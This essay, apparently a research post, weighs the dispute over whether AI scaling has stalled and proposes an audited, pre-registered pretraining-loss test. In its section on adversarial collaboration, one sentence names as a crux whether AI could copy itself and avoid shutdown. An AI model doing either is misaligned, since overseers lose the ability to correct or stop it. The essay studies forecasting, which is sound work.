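Sometimes an event meets the wording of a criterion but not its intent. In February 2025, Marcus listed "still no GPT-5" among the signs that scaling had disappointed. OpenAI released GPT-5 six months later, so the statement was no longer literally true. But people had understood the name to mean a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-3, built with a similar increase in compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If so, OpenAI gave the lesser name to the model trained with more compute. If Fortune was right that the name GPT-4.5 signalled only an incremental improvement, the choice of name depended on the result and could not serve as an independent test of it. Marcus conceded in August that he had been deeply wrong to expect OpenAI to save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

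Both sides also treated GPT-5 as the result of a scaling test that never took place. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT, so many people expected GPT-5 to show what the next hundredfold increase would bring. Based on tmychow's estimate for GPT-4, that would have meant about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5 did.

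OpenAI's decision not to do the larger run still suggests that a bigger pretraining run was a poor use of money in 2025, though it leaves open what such a run would have achieved. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. Epoch AI adds that rivals were pressing OpenAI to release something soon, and that post-training a model of GPT-4.5's size would have needed too much time or too much compute for experiments.

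A claim without a date or size is very hard to refute. Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, recalls saying for nearly three years that pure scaling "would eventually run out". Each improved model is compatible with this, because "eventually" may not have come yet. In *Hot take*, he allows for either a wall or "massively diminishing returns", but scaling laws predict diminishing returns too, and he doesn't say how large a shortfall would count as massive. Altman's "there is no wall" and tmychow's forecast that pretraining "will eventually come back" also lack a date and a size.

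### The Duhem–Quine problem

Better wording would block most of these escapes, but one difficulty would remain. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described it in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it in 1951 from physics to knowledge in general. A theory *T* almost never predicts an observation *O* by itself. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on:

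If *T* and *A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ, then *O*.

If *O* doesn't happen, it follows only that at least one item on the list is false. We can't tell which one from logic alone, so someone who favors *T* can always blame an assumption.

For example, take the prediction that a model with ten times the compute will be clearly better than its predecessor. It depends on at least these assumptions:

| Assumption | How a proponent could blame it |
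|---|---|
| The developer really used ten times the compute | GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 |
| The training run had no serious faults | A wrong learning rate or an unstable layer raised the loss |
| The data were as good as before | The developer ran short of fresh text |
| The benchmark measures what pretraining improves | GPT-4.5 faced tests that suit reasoning models |
| The comparison is with the right model | People compared GPT-4.5 with o3-mini, not GPT-4 |

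Any of these excuses may be true. Marin's engineers found real faults of the second kind before their largest run. gw attributed OpenAI's flat loss to the company's failure to scale up pretraining for two years, which is quite plausible and would mean the first assumption was wrong.

Critics depend on auxiliary assumptions too. Someone who predicts that scale won't eliminate a certain type of error assumes that developers won't fix it some other way. Marcus found that GPT-5 could count the r's in "blueberries" by the time he tried it, and he described the miscounting as an initial problem that had already been corrected. He may well be right that it was a narrow fix. But if critics explain every error that disappears as a narrow fix, no such disappearance can count as evidence against them.

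Rejecting all such excuses would be a mistake, because some turn out to be right. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that all the planets were known. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. This time the fault was in Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the oddity without a new planet.

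The philosopher Imre Lakatos used cases like these around 1970 to distinguish good revisions from bad ones. He divided a research programme into a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of assumptions, which they adjust when predictions fail. Adjusting the belt is legitimate if the revised version makes a new prediction that could turn out false. Lakatos called a programme progressive if some of these new predictions come true, and degenerating if its supporters only explain away failures afterwards. By this standard, both of Le Verrier's revisions were legitimate, including the wrong one, because he told other astronomers where to look.

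Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend pointed out a weakness in this standard. A degenerating programme can recover, and Lakatos gave no time limit after which its supporters ought to give up. Readers can therefore use the standard to judge who is making excuses now, but not to predict who will turn out to be right.

### Which revisions earn credit

Epoch AI and tmychow both gave up the simple view that the largest training run produces the best model. They argued that spending on post-training temporarily brought larger gains, so companies had paused scaling up pretraining. This revised view could be proved wrong, because it implies that the scaling will resume. Epoch AI also predicted that the next flagship, "GPT-6", would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

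The outcome so far is mixed. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, which is consistent with a return to scaling up pretraining, but the company hasn't published GPT-6's compute. tmychow's assumptions imply that GPT-4.5 used about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice as much as most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic therefore made much of its progress that year without matching a run that OpenAI had finished by early 2025, which counts against the view that larger runs drive most of the improvement.

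gw's account of a research backlog also earns provisional credit, because it implies that the fall in loss will slow down within a year or so.

The advice to change the thing you scale earns no credit because it doesn't predict which replacement will work or how well. The Algorithmic Bridge also discusses DeepSeek, a Chinese company that matched a leading OpenAI model with far fewer GPUs than its American rivals. The post calls this the exception that proves the rule, because DeepSeek would have done better with more chips. That is probably true, but if success with many GPUs supports the bitter lesson and success with few doesn't count against it, neither case is much of a test. The post's claim that xAI's cluster gave the company a major advantage in the next phase of AI is easier to prove wrong. That advantage has not put xAI at the top of the ECI, where an OpenAI model has the highest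 score.

Marcus's record is just as uneven. In *GPT 4.5 is no GPT-5*, he predicted before GPT-4.5's release that it was unlikely to revolutionise AI, and most people who tried it agreed. He deserves credit, but less than it first seems, because The Information had already reported that the model would probably fall short of high expectations.

Marcus's best revision concerns reasoning models. When these began to improve quickly, he argued in February 2025 that the gains would come mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate huge amounts of verified data, and would carry over poorly to the open-ended real world. His 2022 article had not made this prediction, which could easily have been wrong. Epoch AI later found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. By Lakatos's standard, the revision is progress for the critics' side, even though Marcus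 also admitted that the new method worked.

The same column predicted "a major correction, possibly soon", which has not happened in the 21 months since. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was still growing fourfold a year in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

After GPT-5, Marcus defined hitting a wall as "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." He says he meant this in 2022, and he did name truthfulness and reasoning then, so he has not simply changed his claim. But nearly every technology fits the definition unless someone lists the dimensions in advance and says how little improvement counts as being stuck. Marcus also argues that the failures are "principled", because these models can't generalise far beyond their training data without explicit symbolic models of the world. He could make that claim testable by naming a task,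 such as playing legal chess, that no model will do reliably without a symbolic component. Looking for the symbolic component only after a model succeeded would just protect the theory from being disproved.

### Is the argument only about words?

Some readers may think the two sides are only arguing over the word "scaling", and that only what AI can do matters. To check whether a dispute is verbal, the philosopher David Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree.

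Much of the GPT-5 dispute disappears under this rule, once the words "scaling" and "wall" are removed. Marcus reports that the model makes errors in chess and vision and is slightly better than its latest rivals. Epoch AI reports that it can do software tasks 25 times as long as those GPT-4 could do. Neither has reason to deny what the other found. There is still a factual disagreement over whether more training of the same kind will remove the remaining errors.

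The reply is therefore right for people who only need to know what a system can do now. A company choosing accounting software should test it on accounts. A hospital worried about AI-assisted hacking should find out what attackers can currently do with AI, regardless of whether those abilities came from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

Someone deciding whether to pay for a training run ten times as large needs to know what the extra compute will add with everything else held fixed. A chart of rising capabilities can't show this because it combines the effects of compute, data, algorithms and post-training.

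The difference between scaling pretraining and scaling post-training can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. As an illustration, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's costs at around $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Tripling pretraining would have cost another $400 million, and tripling post-training another $4 million. Epoch AI judged that new reasoning methods made the cheaper option at least as useful. A funder who took rising capabilities in 2025 as evidence that scaling worked, and so paid for a larger pretraining run, could have bought a similar improvement through post-training for about a hundredth of the price.

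The same decision might have been right a year later. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from a hundredth of pretraining compute to equal it in eight months, and tripling it would then cost as much as tripling pretraining. The funder should also consider spending the money on data. In Patel and Han's small-scale tests, six years of improvements in public datasets were worth slightly more than the tenfold increase in compute on offer.

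Governments face a similar question when they consider slowing AI down. Limits on chips would work well if most progress came from larger training runs, but much less well if it came from better methods. Ivanov calculates from the trend in open-weight models that a cap on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, assuming the leading closed models follow the same trend.

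## How should a test be written so that its outcome is hard to dispute?

A test of scaling is useful only if the two sides expect different results from it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if scaling continues ÷ probability of the result if it has hit a wall)

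The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if scaling continues divided by its probability if there is a wall. Suppose a reader thinks the two views are equally likely, and the result has a probability of 0.9 if scaling continues and 0.2 if there is a wall. The ratio is 4.5, so odds of 1 to 1 become 4.5 to 1, or about 82% for "continues". If the probability under a wall were 0.8 instead, the ratio would be only 1.125 and the reader would end up at about 53%.

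If the result doesn't occur, the reader's probability drops to 11% in the first case and 33% in the second. So failing an easy test is fairly informative, but passing it provides almost no evidence. RAND's question about a 10²⁷ FLOP training run is an easy test, since it could resolve Yes even after a large slowdown.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot to find results that would be informative to people who already disagreed. They asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Participants then gave the probabilities they would hold after various hypothetical results. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would rise to 20.5% and 18%, which implies a likelihood ratio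 close to 1 for the median expert and about 2.5 for the median superforecaster. A better-than-human score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have changed neither group's forecasts much, because many participants already expected one by 2027. These figures are fragile because the pilot had only 18 participants, whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, such questions are cheap to ask before paying for a test.

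### A complete test

Suppose a company and a critic want to know whether pretraining still works at a scale beyond any publicly known run. The numbers here are illustrative. The company's small models, trained with up to 10²⁵ FLOP, fit a scaling law with an irreducible loss of 0.450, a reducible loss of 0.100 at 10²⁵ FLOP and an exponent of 0.15. A hundred times more compute should halve the reducible loss, so the predicted total loss at 10²⁷ FLOP is 0.500. If the exponent halved beyond 10²⁵ FLOP, the total would be 0.521, and if progress stopped, it would stay at 0.550.

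The two sides could sign these terms:

1. Claim: the test decides whether pretraining loss falls as fast as the registered scaling law predicts, and nothing else.
2. Compute: the company pretrains one model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times the largest run in the fit. Reinforcement learning doesn't count towards the total.
3. Recipe: the company deposits the full recipe with an auditor before the run. The small models go through every change of data planned for the large one.
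4. Text: once the company has frozen its training data, the auditor collects newly written prose and code and keeps it sealed. The auditor measures the small models on it, and later the large one.
5. Unit: the auditor reports loss in bits per byte, at a fixed context length.
6. Prediction: loss will fall by 0.050, from 0.550 to 0.500. At least 90% of that fall (a loss of 0.505 or lower) means "continues". At most 70% (0.515 or higher) means "slower". Anything between is "undecided".
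7. Capability: the company gives its 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP models the same post-training, and the auditor scores both on the ECI benchmarks. This is a second result and can't change the first.
8. Resolution source: the auditor's first signed report decides. The terms name a deputy in case the auditor can't finish.
9. Missing disclosure: the company authorises the auditor in advance to publish the result without further consent. If the auditor can't measure the model within 60 days of the end of the run, the test is void and the auditor publishes the reason.
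10. Deadline: if no qualifying run has finished by 31 December 2028, the test is void and neither side may count it as a win.

| Clause | Loophole it closes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Switching to revenue or silly mistakes once the loss is known | The answer is narrow |
| Compute | Blaming scaling for a model that nobody scaled up | About $800 million, at GPT-4.5's estimated price per FLOP |
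| Recipe | Hiding a slowdown behind improvements | The company can't adopt discoveries made during the run |
| Text | Training on the test, or choosing a flattering text afterwards | The run starts later, and nobody else can repeat the measurement until the auditor releases the text |
| Unit | Changing the tokenizer or the context length | Almost nothing |
| Prediction | Arguing over a near miss | An expensive run may end undecided |
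| Capability | Crediting scale with gains from better post-training | Extra post-training, with methods that may not suit the larger model |
| Resolution source | Shopping for a friendlier estimate | A mistake in the first report may stand |
| Missing disclosure | Keeping quiet about a bad result | The company gives up control of an embarrassing number |
| Deadline | Saying that the result will come "eventually" | Years of waiting may settle nothing |

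Bits per byte is the usual loss per token divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), which converts it to bits, and then by the average number of bytes per token, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. For example, a loss of 2.0 per token with 4-byte tokens is 0.72 bits per byte. With 5-byte tokens, equally good predictions would have a loss of 2.5 per token, which is also 0.72 bits per byte.

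The critic has to check the prediction as well as the result. A company that picks its own formula could pick one that predicts a high loss, which would be easy to beat. To prevent this, the auditor should fit at least one other standard formula to the same small runs, and the company and the critic should agree on the predicted loss before the large run starts.

The zones depend on the size of the forecast error, which the company can estimate by forecasting the losses of models it has already trained. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.005, a tenth of the predicted fall in loss, and that one large run in ten has a hidden fault that pushes its loss into the "slower" zone.

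| Zone | Probability if the law continues | Probability if the exponent halves | Belief in "continues", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 75% | under 1% | over 99% |
| Undecided | 15% | 11% | 57% |
| Slower | 10% | 89% | 10% |

A loss in the middle zone changes the reader's confidence by only 7 percentage points, so awarding it to either side would be nearly arbitrary. The 99% figure is too high because it assumes that the company followed the recipe. If one run in ten contained an undisclosed improvement large enough to hide a slowdown, a loss in the top zone would leave the reader only about 88% confident. The auditor therefore needs the training logs as well as the finished model.

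In a test of capability, the choice of post-training can matter more than the extra compute. Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. If a company could use its newest post-training on only the large model, that model could pass the test even if scale contributed nothing.

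With post-training fixed, a 100-fold increase in compute should raise a model's ECI score by very roughly 11 points. At fourfold growth a year, that increase takes 3.3 years. Non-reasoning models would gain about 20 points in that time, and a little over half of the gain would come from compute if methods improve threefold a year. But ECI scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with a confidence interval from 149 to 157. If both models being compared have intervals that wide, the difference between their scores could be off by nearly 6 points. The auditor could then distinguish the expected gain from no gain, but not from half the expected gain.

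There is a real chance that the test will be void. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than a tenth of the required 10²⁷ FLOP, so Anthropic may not need a run this large for some time. The parties could lower the compute requirement, but developers have already trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so they would learn less about what comes next from a test at that level.

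The company could also cause a void by refusing access after seeing a disappointing training loss. Suppose companies refused access after half the results in the "slower" zone and never after any others. The probability of a refusal would then be 5% if the law continues and 44% if the exponent halves. After a refusal, the reader should put the probability that the law continues at 10%, the same as if the auditor had published the bad result. Neither side formally wins when a test is void, but readers may still draw conclusions from the reason the auditor gives.

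### Opponents who draft the test together

Ideally, the critic would write half of these clauses. In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a decisive test together (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Each side must show that it can describe the other's view fairly, and both agree beforehand on what data would move them towards the other's position. A neutral umpire often enforces these rules.

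In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on whether AI will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100, which is a harder question than scaling. It recruited 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. A crux was a question, usually resolving by 2030, whose answer would change their forecasts for 2100. Participants and staff thought of about 250 cruxes. The staff turned 33 into forecasting questions for ten-minute answers, and the most promising of those received about an hour's work from each forecaster.

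For the main cruxes, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider catastrophe if it happened. Together with their current forecast, these estimates determine what they should believe if it doesn't happen. In one of the report's examples, a participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and the crux a 20% chance, and would lower the catastrophe forecast to 6.2% if the crux happened. If it doesn't happen, the forecast has to rise to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The same calculation would help with predictions about scaling. A proponent who says that a good result would make them more confident has to accept that a bad one would make them less confident, and can work out by how much.

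The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4, which was unrelated to the project. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Even so, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress in many AI capabilities, a common topic in public arguments, was not a strong crux.

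But participants could summarise the opposing arguments well, so they probably didn't disagree mainly because of misunderstanding. The long wait between 2030 and 2100 probably explains much of why the effect was small. A dispute over the next large model's loss doesn't have that problem, because the test result and the claim are almost the same thing.

Opponents may also find they have nothing to test yet. In July 2025, people behind the fast scenario *AI 2027* and the more sceptical essay *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. Eli, Thomas and colleagues report in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that the two camps were surprised to find none. Both think it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI will outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini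 2.5, so another benchmark record would do very little to settle their argument. They said they were still working together on measures that would.

Compromise can also weaken a test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that experiments on which every theory can make a prediction may concern only a peripheral part of each theory. The revenue thresholds in the bet on an AI crash had this weakness. Remmelt and Marcus had also considered using the share of AI companies in the start-up program Y Combinator, but the trader thought the program's staff would react early to a crash, while Remmelt thought they would react last.

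*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports survey responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the collaborations harder than ordinary research, partly because of long discussions about methods at the start, but thought the results were better. They rarely gave up their original theories. One said that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is.

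### Lists of indicators

Some writers have published lists of signs to watch instead of a single test. Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from around the start of 2025, is one of the better ones because it bases its indicators on the differences between two scenarios. In the slow scenario, more data and larger models stop driving progress, and reasoning models stay useful mainly for tasks with clear right answers. In the fast scenario, AI accelerates AI research and agents become truly useful in 2026. Newman expected that, if the fast scenario was right, there would be major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

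The dates are a real strength. But many of the indicators would be hard to score:

| Indicator of fast progress | Problem |
|---|---|
| A larger model brings an advance like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, preferably before the end of 2025 | No measure of "like" |
| Spending on data centers keeps growing geometrically | Growth of 5% a year is also geometric |
| At least one breakthrough a year on a par with reasoning models | Nobody to judge what is on a par |
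| AI agents become widely adopted | Slow adoption wouldn't necessarily count against the fast scenario if regulation or entrenched interests caused it |

If OpenAI's loss figures had been public, they could have made the first indicator precise. Loss fell less than half as much from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the indicator would have failed in 2025. The model that reached a loss of 0.76 in 2026 would have passed easily if it is larger, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it is.

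Newman thought the most important sign was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that outsiders would be able to see it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on that question. Its list of indicators, which comes from a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, includes the size of the tasks that companies hand to AI, the gap between internal and public models, and the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss. The report marks which indicators are easy to collect and which would be especially valuable. It also describes weaknesses. For instance, hiring patterns may change only after AI has taken over the work.

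Most of these are quantities to track, with no level at which either side would have to concede. The workshop found this to be a deep problem, because both camps hold assumptions that let them explain away contrary evidence. When models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a limit on general intelligence. People who expect fast progress blame the software connecting the model to the computer and say scores will soon catch up. Each explanation would be testable if it came with a deadline. For example, those who expect fast progress could say that if models still fail at these tasks 18 months after better software arrives, the software was not the reason.

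### Rules and judges

A precise rule can give an absurd result when something unforeseen happens, while a judge can be biased or seem biased. One solution is to use many judges. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a question on whether more than half of the institute's own panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Under the question's definition, the AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Nobody is likely to measure all of that, so the panel votes. A majority of experts is harder to sway than one person, but the panelists are also forecasting their own future votes.

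The same survey shows why the rules need to cover timing. Panelists predicted the length of the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. Anyone who answered after that had a much easier question, so a test should stop accepting predictions before the first relevant result can appear.

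Strict rules matter most when forecasters grade themselves. State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades 69 of the annual review's own 78 public forecasts since 2018 and gives a reason for each verdict. A forecast counts as "partial" if it had the right direction but failed a specific condition, such as a threshold that AI approached but did not cross. The page reports one accuracy figure that gives partials half credit and a strict one that gives them none. Publishing both is sensible because a generous grader who turns misses into partials raises only the first figure.

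In the test of pretraining loss, the measured loss should determine the zone, and the auditor should judge only whether the run was valid, which means checking that the recipe stayed fixed and that no fault spoiled the training. The auditor should rule on this before measuring the large model on the sealed text, because anyone who has just seen a disappointing loss will look harder for a fault.

### One decisive test or many small ones

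Several modest tests can replace a strong one. Suppose a developer has a 0.7 probability of passing each of five tests if scaling continues and 0.4 if it has stalled. Passing four of the five has a likelihood ratio of 1.75⁴ × 0.5, or about 4.7. This raises an undecided reader's probability that scaling continues from 50% to 82%, about the same as passing the single test with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2.

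That works only if the tests are independent. Five benchmarks run on one model share its data and its faults. If they always passed or failed together, they would amount to one test, and passing all five would leave the reader only 64% confident. Tests on models from different companies would be much better, and the set could still be used if one company refused access.

A set of tests also needs weights that are fixed in advance. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates that the scenario's quantitative measures progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a critic objected that the most important measure was how much AI speeds up its own development, which had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of the people behind the scenario replied that nobody can observe this speed-up directly, and that the figure was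 so low mostly because they had since changed their estimate of where it started. Both points are reasonable, but giving that measure half the weight and the 65% figure the other half would make the overall figure 41%. Without weights fixed in advance, readers could reasonably describe the same year as roughly on course or as badly behind.

### Who could run it

Only the largest companies can afford a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about 370 times the compute used for Marin's biggest model. An open laboratory could still try out the whole procedure at its own scale, for instance by predicting a run of 10²⁴ FLOP from runs of up to 10²² FLOP, with a sealed text and an outside auditor. Disputes over the wording would then come up in a run that uses a thousandth of the compute.

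The companies have the models but little obligation to disclose anything about them. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders rely almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" to learn how far companies have automated their research, and that the first transparency laws for frontier AI don't focus on the subject. Much the same is true of loss figures. However, a company wouldn't have to reveal much to take part. The auditor could confirm that compute rose 100-fold and report that the model achieved, say, 93% of the predicted fall in loss, without publishing the loss itself, the size of the model or the training recipe. Competitors would still learn that scaling up had been worth trying, which a company might consider its most valuable secret.

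More of the disputants would accept an independent auditor than one might expect. Eli and colleagues, who disagree about nearly everything beyond the next few years, all want independent auditors to evaluate frontier systems during and at the end of training. But a company can give an auditor access and still redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's October 2026 assessment. The contract for a scaling test should therefore exempt the result from redaction, and the critic should have a say in choosing the auditor.
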